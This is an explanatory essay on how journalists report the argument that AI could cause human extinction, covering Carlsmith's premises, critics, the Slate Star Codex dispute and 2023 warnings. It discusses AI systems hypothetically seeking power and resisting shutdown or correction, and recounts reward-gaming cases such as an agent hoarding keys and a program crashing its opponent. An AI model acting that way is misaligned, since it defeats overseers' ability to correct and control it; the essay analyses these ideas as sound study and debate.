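# How journalists cover the argument that AI could cause human extinction

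## What the argument claims and how a news story is made

The existential-risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Philosophers and computer scientists had worked on it for years, mostly in books and specialist papers. It became regular news in 2023, when hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Some signatories ran the companies that build the most capable systems.

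Other experts think the argument is mistaken, or too speculative for the attention it gets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a survey, also from 2023, of researchers at leading AI conferences. Asked to suppose that AI comes to outperform people at every task, 38 percent of them gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, while 62 percent did not.

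Reporters cannot check the claim against a record because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Many of the people they would call for comment also stand to gain or lose money or reputation depending on the answer. Scholars of journalism found similar problems earlier in coverage of elections and climate change, and most of the terms used to describe them come from that work.

### The argument in five steps

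Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set the argument out as six premises while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Joining his first two and dropping his deadline of 2070 gives five:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans. They will do so because such systems would be extremely useful.
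2. The builders will not reliably get the goals they intended. Systems with subtly wrong goals will be easier to make than systems with the right ones, and will look good enough to release.
3. Some of these systems will seek power and resist correction, because a system that stays switched on, keeps its goals and controls more resources is better placed to achieve almost anything.
4. People will fail to stop them, and will lose control for good.
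5. The result will be fatal to everyone, or will leave the survivors with no say over their future.

The problem with goals has already appeared on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned a goal close to the intended one, and nobody could see the difference until the setting changed.

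The argument's last step covers more outcomes than most headlines do. Carlsmith's version ends with humanity permanently disempowered, which does not necessarily mean extinct. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts three outcomes as humanity's failure to survive: extinction, near-extinction, and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. A reporter who writes "extinction" may be reporting a narrower claim than the source made.

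Carlsmith also estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these estimates to get the probability of the whole argument. Someone who gives each of five premises a 60 percent chance ends up at about 8 percent overall, and so thinks catastrophe unlikely despite thinking every premise more likely than not. Carlsmith's own total was about 5 percent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

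Critics reject different steps. Some reject step 1 because they see no credible path to such machines in the near term. Ten guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, took this view in interviews analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gathers other objections from the press and popular books. The psychologist Steven Pinker also disputes step 1, arguing that if a machine would be that dangerous, people shouldn't build it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute rejects step 2 because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, rejected step 4 in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential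 risk, chiefly from malicious use. A few philosophers reject step 5, arguing that a future without humans would not be a catastrophe.

Thorstad's objection to step 3 is the most developed of these. He grants that power would help a system reach many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that the system would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things too. He adds that language models already understand such limits. When he asked one whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The bank robbery example, which doesn't rely on a model's testimony, seems to me the stronger part of his case.

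The bank example doesn't depend on what a model reports about itself. The refusal is weaker evidence because a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them, as Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends step 3 against objections of this kind, but argues only that the step is credible given present research, not that it is established.

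Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI does now. This popular objection does not reject any step of the extinction argument. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for it, since attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. One of those colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk. A news story that sets an extinction warning against the distraction objection is pairing two claims that can both be true.

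To locate the disagreement more exactly, Koçak and colleagues used language models to break the podcast guests' reasoning into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk. About 40 percent of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent present facts, and 11 percent values. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, but if the pattern holds more widely, ordinary fact-checking will settle little of this dispute.

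Tests of existing systems don't settle whether AI could cause human extinction either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence of abilities that could undermine human control, but judges current abilities insufficient for a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for such scenarios as weak because testing methods are immature, not because the risk has been found to be low.

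### From the interview to the reader

A claim passes through several people before it can affect anyone's opinion. A source makes the claim, a reporter decides whom to quote and checks what they said, and an editor cuts the story and writes the headline. Readers see part of the result, perhaps only the headline. Public opinion may then shift, and officials may act.

Each link needs its own evidence. A source's recollection of an interview is anecdotal evidence about the first link. In a content analysis, researchers code many articles by fixed rules and count what they contain. This shows what newspapers printed, but not how readers interpreted it. To study that, researchers need a framing experiment, in which they show different texts to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. Polls track opinion over time but rarely show what caused a change.

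Source selection, a reporter's choice of whom to interview and quote, can have large effects. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites an earlier count of American climate coverage in which scientists were the most quoted group in 1988. Government officials overtook them in 1989 and 1990, often relaying sceptics' findings. Reporter selection includes sources' decisions about which journalists to talk to, and the hiring and funding that determine who covers AI.

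False balance means giving two sides equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly split. Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human influence and to purely natural variation, although climate scientists broadly agreed on the human contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff argue that reporters lack the time and expertise to test a scientific claim, so they quote both sides instead.

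The study also measured coverage of what to do about warming, and Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses scientific findings with views on what ought to be done. The objection doesn't affect the study's figure on causes, but that figure is old. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and judged 90 percent of the relevant articles accurate. Climate coverage could also be judged against a settled expert view, which doesn't exist for AI. What balance requires without one came into dispute after the extinction warnings of spring 2023.

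Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress in a story, which can shape how readers see it. Entman (1993) says in *Framing* that a frame typically includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a suggested remedy. His example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels and recommended support for the other side. Entman argues that reporters can follow every rule of objectivity and still produce a one-sided frame if they scatter the opposing facts through the story. He also warns that a frame in the text may not influence the audience.

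Agenda-setting is the idea that the amount of coverage affects which subjects people think are important. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw reported interviews with 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election. They compared the issues these voters named with the issues that local and national media had stressed, and found a correlation of 0.967, close to a perfect match. They noted that the correlation did not prove that the coverage had influenced the voters. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field later studied the attributes of issues as well as their prominence, which brought it closer to framing. The two ideas are still distinct, because heavy coverage of AI could make the subject seem important to readers without persuading any of them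 that AI will cause human extinction.

### The strongest case, from a source and from a reporter

Strongest-case framing means setting out an argument fully and in its best form before raising any objection. A source can do this in an interview, and a reporter can do it in a story. Either can happen without the other, since a source may give the full argument to a reporter who prints only a few words of it, and a reporter may reconstruct the full argument from published papers after a vague interview. Under some accounts of journalistic fairness, reporters should do this. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who holds that fairness on political and social questions means presenting the most compelling arguments of both sides.

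A softened case leaves out extinction, or puts milder harms first, so as to sound more acceptable. Suppose a reporter asks a researcher how worried people should be about AI. Both of the following answers are invented. The first is at full strength:

> "I think there's a real chance AI kills everyone. Companies are trying to build systems that are better than we are at science, strategy and persuasion, and I expect them to succeed. They can't reliably check what goals these systems end up with after training. A system with the wrong goals has a reason to stop us switching it off or retraining it. If it's more capable than we are, it probably wins, and its goals need not include keeping us alive. I'm least sure that it would fight correction, so that's the step I'd question if I were you."

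The second is softened:

> "We're already seeing misinformation, and a lot of jobs are going to change. As the systems get more powerful there are longer-term safety questions too, and there could be serious harms if we don't get the guardrails right."

The softened answer contains nothing false, but it only hints at step 1 and omits the other four. A reporter could therefore print every word without printing the existential-risk argument, and a critic would find no step to dispute. The answer is candid if the researcher mainly worries about jobs and misinformation, and softened only if the researcher believes the stronger claim but withholds it.

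The full-strength answer is long, and an editor who keeps only its first sentence prints the conclusion without the reasons, which is more alarming and less persuasive than the whole answer. Even long interviews leave out reasons. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 percent of the podcast guests' conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Boykoff and Boykoff observe that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal space favours the familiar side. Coverage of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers some evidence of how much of a source's wording reaches print.

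## The New York Times and Slate Star Codex: how sources choose reporters

Many people who worry about AI are reluctant to talk to reporters, and when they explain why, they often bring up a February 2021 New York Times article about Slate Star Codex. The blog was popular with the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. The rationalists took up the argument that AI could cause human extinction long before most newspapers did.

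### The blogger's name

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote the blog under his first and middle names and kept his surname off it. In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the Times, told him he was preparing an article. Alexander (2020) wrote that month that Metz had described a mostly positive piece about the blog as a gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of others on the coronavirus. But Metz had discovered his surname and intended to print it.

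Alexander asked the reporter not to publish his real name. He thought that patients who could read his daily opinions would form too personal a relationship with him, and he worried about stalkers. The Times refused, so he deleted the blog and left a single post explaining why. In his *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), he says that 513,000 people read that post. His supporters' petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com* (2020), asked the paper's editors to leave the name out, and more than 7,500 people signed it.

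Metz gave his side in March 2024 to Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger, who published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024). Metz said that Alexander was influential and that the Times withholds a fact about an influential person only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He also said he had found Alexander's full name in less than five minutes. In *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says About Media Gatekeeping* (2021), a writer at the magazine Reason accepted that anyone could have found the name through Google, but objected that the Times had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases.

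Metz's five-minute search for Alexander's name seems beside the point, because he started from the blog. Alexander was worried about a patient who knew his name but had never heard of the blog. That patient's search was probably much harder, as one reader of the interview remarked. Metz's general rule is easier to defend, since a newspaper that let influential people choose which facts it prints would be of little use to its readers.

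### The article and its critics

By the time Metz (2021) published the article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, Alexander had quit his job and started blogging again, now under his full name. The argument then shifted to whether the article misrepresented him. *The Framers and the Framed* (2021), an essay on the controversy, identifies about half a dozen separate disputes and criticizes people for repeatedly conflating them.

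One passage drew most of the anger. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", the co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who had proposed a link between race and IQ. In the next sentence he wrote that Alexander had elsewhere pointed out Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander had sided with Murray in a post about poverty. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old trucker could retrain as a programmer, and both favoured a basic income. Each of Metz's sentences is defensible on its own, but together they lead the reader to think that Alexander shares Murray's views on race.

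Metz told Davis that the passage was true, and that a lot of reporting left out of the story showed Alexander and his community "dancing around" the subject. It may have, but readers couldn't weigh it, and the post Metz did cite is evidence of something else. Entman thought reporters could build this kind of one-sided frame from accurate facts.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, also disputed how the article paraphrased her. It said she felt that discussing both critics and supporters of the blog could be unfair, and that she wanted Metz to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she had criticised "both sides" journalism and had suggested ways to find out whether the blog drew readers into right-wing extremism, such as checking the blog's own reader surveys or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz replied that he had checked everything with her beforehand and that she objected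 only after publication.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Metz had contacted for the story, read it as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021) he partly agreed, because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. The economics writer Noah Smith objected in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021) that tech leaders had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. That is a fair reply to a claim about the whole industry, but it doesn't address how the blog affected a few of its readers.

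Alexander believed the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. His evidence was that people "in the know" had warned him to expect it. In *Slate Star Codex* (2021), the political journalist Matthew Yglesias called the article terrible but found Alexander's explanation too conspiratorial.

The main objections to the article were about race, feminism and politics, so they show little about how Metz or anyone else would report an argument about extinction.

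### To refuse or to talk

Aaronson wrote at first that he would keep talking to journalists, even Metz, but he changed his mind within days. When Davis mentioned three years later that he had met Metz, some acquaintances told him that talking to journalists made sense but that Metz was "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Others advised against talking to journalists at all.

The case for refusing to talk to any reporter starts with the reporter's control over the story. A reporter can quote only half of a sentence, and a correction reaches far fewer people than the story did. One commenter on *Some ideas for interacting with reporters* compares reporters to the police and recommends saying "no comment" unless there is a very specific reason to take the risk.

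Nathan Young, who wrote *Advice for journalists*, doesn't go that far, although he has said that he treats journalists "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". He talks to those he trusts and gives no quotes to reporters who won't take responsibility for their headlines. Many people have told him that editors write the headlines, but he suspects that reporters have more say than they admit. Asking them to do so carries little risk, since an angry answer is itself a warning. In May 2025 he opened a forum thread where people could nominate journalists and vote on whether to trust them.

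Critics of Young's post replied that reporters who check every quotation with the speaker will never expose anyone powerful. They cited Piper, who published her conversation with the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. A defender answered that important revelations come mostly from insiders who want to expose a problem, and that those insiders need accurate quotation more than anyone. Both sides have a point because they are thinking of different interviews. A researcher explaining an argument can ask to check a quotation without depriving the public of anything, but letting an executive under scrutiny do the same could prevent the story from being published.

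Other people in AI safety wanted as much coverage as they could get. *Keep Making AI Safety News* (2023), a post from the weeks when the subject first became regular news, urged them to accept every interview request and worry much less about careful wording or hostile interviewers. It held up Pete Buttigieg as a model, a small-town mayor who accepted nearly every invitation while running for president and ended up in the cabinet. The commenter who wrote the longest reply disagreed strongly, warning that interviewers press people into roles such as the enemy of the AI companies, and that people who stop choosing their words carefully will say things they later regret or never believed. The commenter added that attention had politicised global warming and might do the same to extinction risk, a danger the post didn't address.

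Katja Grace, who has run surveys of AI researchers, has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists. In *Talking to journalists* she says that she answers whatever they ask, without much of an agenda, and can recall about two stories that felt unfair or unfriendly. One magazine piece called her an "oversharer", which she considers accurate. She says her experience may differ from other people's because she has lower expectations of a summary, minds a bad story less, or is likeable. She doesn't claim that her policy is safe for others.

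Her record of interviews is longer than anyone else's in this debate, but people whose first interview goes badly tend not to give many more, so her experience may be better than most. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as harm. Commenters beneath her post objected to the mocking tone of some coverage, and someone asked in reply whether they would prefer an accurate but snarky story to none. Surveys of sources about how accurately reporters quoted them avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on who chooses to post.

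In *Why Talk to Journalists* (November 2025), a pseudonymous reporter who covers AI argues that people in AI safety should talk to the press. If they keep silent, company press officers and opponents of regulation will supply the quotes instead. The reporter believes they overestimate how often sources are misquoted, partly because they have "over-indexed on the Cade Metz incident", and that even a story that misquotes its source may do more good than harm. The reporter also thinks company employees who might become whistleblowers should get to know a journalist before they need one.

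As a reporter who needs sources, the author has an interest here. A critic asked what happens if a reporter gets one statement in ten wrong and that statement is the most important one. The author answered that errors cluster in passages that get little scrutiny, such as a hurried paragraph on how a language model works. That is plausible for technical details, but the Murray passage was among the most damaging in the article.

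Refusing to talk to a reporter also has limits. Metz learned Alexander's surname by looking for it, so Alexander could not have kept it from him by staying silent. When Eric Newcomer, a technology journalist who defended the Times article, asked Alexander about a leaked 2014 email, Alexander said he didn't want more pieces about himself. Newcomer published *Weekend reading* (2021) anyway and quoted the refusal.

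Talking to a reporter guarantees little about the resulting coverage either. In August 2025, more than a year after his first interview with Davis, Metz published an article about Lighthaven, a rationalist venue, that referred to the community's "near-religious concerns" about AI. In an audio commentary, he described the claim that AI will soon match the human brain as "an argument based on faith". Davis challenged him on this in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025). He cited METR, a group that tests AI systems, which had found that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that METR had also found AI slowing programmers down, that trends sometimes stop, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that matches the brain.

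Those are reasons to call the forecast uncertain, and Davis told Metz he would have had no complaint if the article had given them. Calling it "faith" suggests that there is no evidence to argue about. One reader of the first interview had already concluded that Metz hears only what he expects to hear, which would make it pointless to give him the strongest argument. But that reader was guessing what Metz thinks from an edited transcript. Metz also broke the story that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI's dangers. People who refuse to speak to Metz are turning away one of the reporters who did most to bring the subject to the public.

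### Choosing a reporter and agreeing terms

Richard Tofel, a former senior manager at the Wall Street Journal and the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wrote *Engaging with the Press* (2024), a guide for sources at Harvard's school of public health. He distinguishes specialist reporters, who cover one subject for years, from generalists, who may be new to it. A specialist can challenge a source's facts and will remember being misled. He advises sources to explain every technical term to a generalist and to feel free to reframe the question. White House reporters, for instance, asked political questions about the pandemic because they knew politics best.

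*Why Talk to Journalists* likewise recommends experienced beat reporters over junior ones. But Tofel observes that the bigger and less expected a story is, the more likely the reporter who calls is to be a generalist, because editors run out of specialists. Sources therefore have the least choice of reporter when the most people are paying attention. Experience also doesn't guarantee sympathy. Metz, for example, covers technology full time and has written a book on the history of modern AI.

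The companion guide, *How to Talk to Journalists* (2025), tells sources to read a reporter's earlier articles and ask whether they are any good, whether they break news or comment on it, and whether the reporter knows the subject. That might not have helped Aaronson, who already knew Metz's reporting on quantum computing. The guide also suggests asking about the story's angle, who else the reporter is talking to, and what they have heard so far. The answers are useful but aren't binding. In June 2020, Metz told Alexander to expect a mostly positive article, but the one that appeared eight months later was very different.

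Tofel would refuse to talk to an outlet only if he doubted its accuracy or its record of keeping agreements with sources. He thinks disagreeing with its politics is a bad reason to refuse, and he too cites Buttigieg, who appeared repeatedly on the hostile Fox News. By that test, hostility alone would not justify avoiding Metz, but the complaints about accuracy might. Neither Alexander nor Davis accuses Metz of breaking an agreement with a source.

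Sources often misunderstand the terms of those agreements:

- On the record means that the reporter can print the source's words with their name and relevant identifying details, as NBCU Academy's guide *On the Record, Off the Record Explained by Chuck Todd* puts it.
- On background means that the reporter can publish the information "only under conditions negotiated with the source", in the Associated Press definition that *What is the purpose of 'background' or 'deep background' quotes?* (2023) quotes. Usually a description such as "a former employee" replaces the name.
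- Off the record generally means that the reporter can't publish the information. *Levels of attribution*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, warns that people often say this when they mean on background, and that reporters sometimes use what they hear as a lead.

Suppose a researcher tells a reporter that her company's newest model resisted shutdown in a test. If she spoke on the record, the story names her. If she spoke on background, it quotes "a researcher at the company". If she spoke off the record, the story contains nothing from her, but the reporter may ask one of her colleagues about the test and quote the colleague.

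Everything is on the record until the reporter agrees otherwise, so a source has to negotiate terms before speaking. *How to Talk to Journalists* advises dropping the jargon and settling how the story will identify the source and whether the reporter will quote or paraphrase. A precise description makes an anonymous source more credible but also easier to identify. The agreement covers only what the reporter publishes, so a source who wants the conversation itself kept secret must ask for that too. Reporters have a strong reason to keep these promises, because they need a good reputation to win over other sources. Tofel adds that when a reporter asks to record, a source who doesn't know them well should also record.

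The guide recommends that people whom reporters call as experts speak on the record almost every time. It also tells them to choose one to three points beforehand, find a simple analogy for each, and make each point in a couple of different ways. Asking the reporter questions about a point can show whether they have understood it. The existential-risk argument set out earlier has five steps, so a source who follows this advice has to drop or combine some of them. The source could do this without softening the case, for example by keeping extinction and the two most disputed steps and leaving out the step that the reporter already accepts.

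Tofel also warns that reporters sometimes want an expert to put into quotable words a conclusion they have already reached. He sees nothing wrong with this if the expert agrees with the conclusion, but he tells sources not to adjust their views to fit it.

### One quotation in a CNN story

*Why Talk to Journalists* argues that one quotation from a source is often enough to connect an article about AI to existential risk, because the reporter might not have seen the connection or had the authority to assert it. Its example is a CNN story from November 2025 about Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and about his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

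That story, *You're not rushing. You're just ready* (Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, 2025), quotes a former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity. The employee calls the race between AI companies "incredibly intense" and thinks they are all rushing to get products out. The story never mentions extinction or a loss of human control. Readers who already know the argument may recognise part of its second step, in which companies release systems that merely look good enough. Others will probably take the remark as an explanation of why a chatbot lacked safeguards, the subject of the rest of the article.

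The quotation may not have added much even on that subject. The family's lawyer had already told CNN that economic pressure led OpenAI to "put profits over safety", and a second former employee said the company had not given mental health enough priority. Still, NBC Palm Springs (2025) kept the remark about the race in its shortened version.

The example supports a smaller claim, that one anonymous source can get competition between AI companies into a story about a death. It doesn't show how often this works, because the author picked a case in which the quotation appeared, and nobody has counted the quotations that reporters left out. It also doesn't show what else the employee said. If the employee talked about extinction and CNN cut it, the example would count against the author's claim. Researchers could test the claim by comparing many full interviews with the resulting stories. In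 a later comment, the author conceded that CNN's reporters and readers probably cared much less about that paragraph than about the main story, but still thought the paragraph was valuable.

### A reporter the community approached

Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, got to know the rationalists after he reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, for the Telegraph around 2014. Most of the press had compared the book to the *Terminator* films, but some rationalists thought Chivers had understood it and emailed him. He began reading their blogs, and in 2016 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the community's founders, for an article about a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. A literary agent then suggested a book, and Chivers wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You*. It was the only book about the community when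 Aaronson, in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* (2020), recommended Chivers's account of the naming dispute.

Even Chivers got only limited access. He went to some meetings, where a rationalist named Paul Crowley looked after him, but Yudkowsky was wary of him and Alexander was standoffish. Chivers was researching his book before the Times contacted Alexander, so the community's distrust of reporters can't have begun with Metz. Chivers thinks many rationalists say whatever seems true to them, get a furious response, and come to expect the same from journalists.

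The book explains the argument through examples a newcomer can follow. In one, researchers set programs to play noughts and crosses against each other, and one program learned to make moves billions of squares off the board. Its opponent crashed while trying to model a board that size and lost by default. The program's behaviour was nothing like what its makers wanted, but it was what they had rewarded. Chivers came away thinking the danger from AI was plausible, but he gives his money to charities that fight malaria and parasitic worms.

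Chivers had a book's length and was interested in whether the argument was right, while Metz had a newspaper article and was mainly interested in the community's influence on the tech industry. Those differences could account for much of the contrast between the two. The rationalists had also read Chivers's work before approaching him, as the guides advise. They had therefore picked someone who already took the argument seriously, so his book can't show what a doubtful reporter would have written after the same conversations.

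## The extinction warnings of spring 2023

Famous people had warned about AI long before 2023, and newspapers covered their warnings much like any other celebrity remark. In late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that its makers were "summoning the demon". Hawking's reason was that machines able to redesign themselves would outpace slowly evolving humans. Editors often illustrated such stories with a robot from the *Terminator* films, and Horváthová (2025) notes in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on British coverage, that news about AI often refers to the same fiction. An early exception was Kelsey Piper's long explainer, published on the news site Vox in December 2018. It went through the argument question by question and included the reasons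 some experts weren't worried. This was a reporter using strongest-case framing, though Piper, like Chivers, already took the argument seriously.

### March to June

In late March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

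Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. In an essay for TIME that week, he wrote that its proposals didn't go far enough, because building a superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. Within days, a reporter asked about the essay at a White House briefing.

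In April the investor Ian Hogarth argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to what he called God-like AI. His essay was the most-read story on the paper's website that day, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critical account of the period. At the start of May, Metz reported Hinton's departure from Google. His story began with Hinton's more immediate worries, fake images and text and then lost jobs, before turning to machines that might threaten humanity. Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google, when he had actually left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

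The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May. In June TIME ran a cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word.

### A letter, an essay and a sentence

A letter with a demand is easy to report because the demand is itself news, and a reporter can ask the companies whether they will comply, then write a second story if they don't. The March letter also gave reasons, written as a series of questions. The signatories asked first whether machines should flood people's information with propaganda, then whether they should take over all the jobs. They went on to ask about building minds that might replace humans, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". A reporter could pick whichever of these harms suited the story, but the letter did not mention extinction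 by name. It understated the concern of signatories who privately expected extinction, though others may have believed exactly what they signed.

Some of the letter's reasoning did last. *Politico*, a September 2026 story in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about an opinion poll, repeated the letter's central idea that safety rules and controls should come before more powerful systems. It attributed the idea to Musk and Wozniak and said they had written the letter, though they had only signed it.

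Yudkowsky had more space than anyone else that spring, and he addressed readers directly rather than through a reporter. He could explain that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that one that didn't care might still have a use for the atoms they are made of. But a long essay also contains more lines to quote, and the one about air strikes was the most quotable. Freethink gives the point about atoms one sentence, calls such scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any, and later lists air strikes on data centres close to talk of burning down laboratories. Readers who saw only that list would not know that the essay presented the strikes as a way for states to enforce an international ban.

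The May statement was twenty-two words long and contained no reason or demand. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept it short because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* adds that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement was meant to help. It succeeded, because editors could not soften a sentence about extinction or treat it as one man's eccentric view when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it.

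The statement gave reporters no reasoning to quote. CJR's introduction prints it in full and names the signatories Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It contrasts them with the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks AI companies shout about a monster to distract people from what the companies are already doing. The introduction includes none of the argument's five steps. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also covered the statement, and its editor, John Mecklin, told CJR that the story simply said the statement had been issued and that people disagreed about the dangers. Both publications have specialised readers, so these two stories can't show what most of the public saw. But both could describe the statement accurately and still leave readers with little to judge it by except who had signed it.

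Hinton's warning has been shortened in a similar way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, lists his Nobel Prize, his Turing Award, his resignation and a figure of 50 percent, taken from a Wikipedia list of extinction risk estimates. People in the field call such a figure p(doom), short for the probability of doom. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei's figure includes what people and governments might do with AI, so the two estimates are for different events.

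Editors also had a commercial reason to print the conclusion first. In mid-2023, Steve Rose of the Guardian tweeted that his article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. He later deleted the tweet, which Freethink quotes. The headline of the worst-case article quoted Yudkowsky, "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." Two articles that differed in more than mood are a poor test of what readers prefer, but an editor looking at those numbers would probably still conclude that readers prefer worst cases.

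### Two complaints about balance

By the end of 2024, people were accusing the press of opposite mistakes. Shakeel Hashim compared AI with climate change in *The media reckons with AGI*, written for Nieman Lab's annual collection of predictions about the news business. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and potentially catastrophic. Journalists then spent decades quoting both sides, and Hashim thinks the public and policymakers took the problem less seriously as a result. He fears a repeat with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. He writes that most journalists scoff at AGI as a marketing stunt, while the people building it sincerely expect to succeed.

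Hashim works for Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, so he has a professional interest in newsrooms covering AI more. He uses his comparison mainly to defend the first step of the existential-risk argument, that very capable systems may arrive soon. He mentions catastrophe as one possible consequence, alongside changes to work, war and democracy. He grants that the people he cites could be wrong.

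Experts don't agree about AI, which weakens the comparison, but 1988 may suit Hashim's purpose better than it first appears. Hansen was ahead of many of his colleagues, and some of them thought he had claimed more than the evidence allowed. The press would have done well to take him seriously then, before the experts had agreed. That doesn't settle how much space reporters should have given to the colleagues who doubted him.

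Freethink makes the opposite complaint. It argues that the press presented the future as either utopia or apocalypse, dwelt on apocalypse, and left out where the warnings came from. The rationalists and the overlapping effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money does the most good, had financed and promoted them. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Freethink wants journalists who report fears of uncontrolled AI to always say who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who funds the work.

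Readers should know these things, and the same things about Hashim, or about a company lobbyist who says there is no risk. But a funder's name can't show whether an AI with the wrong goals would resist correction. Freethink nearly dismisses that question when it writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" any longer to the people making them. The funding story also fits some warnings better than others. Hinton had spent his career building neural networks, and he didn't owe his reputation to either movement.

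Mecklin took a position between the two. He told CJR that scientists and policy experts differ significantly over whether and when machine superintelligence will exist, but he thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin managing the technology. The interviewer pressed him on how the Bulletin, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, could fault engineers for warning about their own invention. Mecklin replied that the magazine publishes conflicting views on every subject it covers, and pointed to a Newsweek article, co-written by the Bulletin's chief executive, whose headline called AI the nuclear bomb of the 21st century.

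A publication that balances its coverage across articles can let each writer make a full case. This serves regular readers well, but someone who follows a link to a single article gets only one side, which is one reason newspapers try to include both in every story.

### What AI researchers answer

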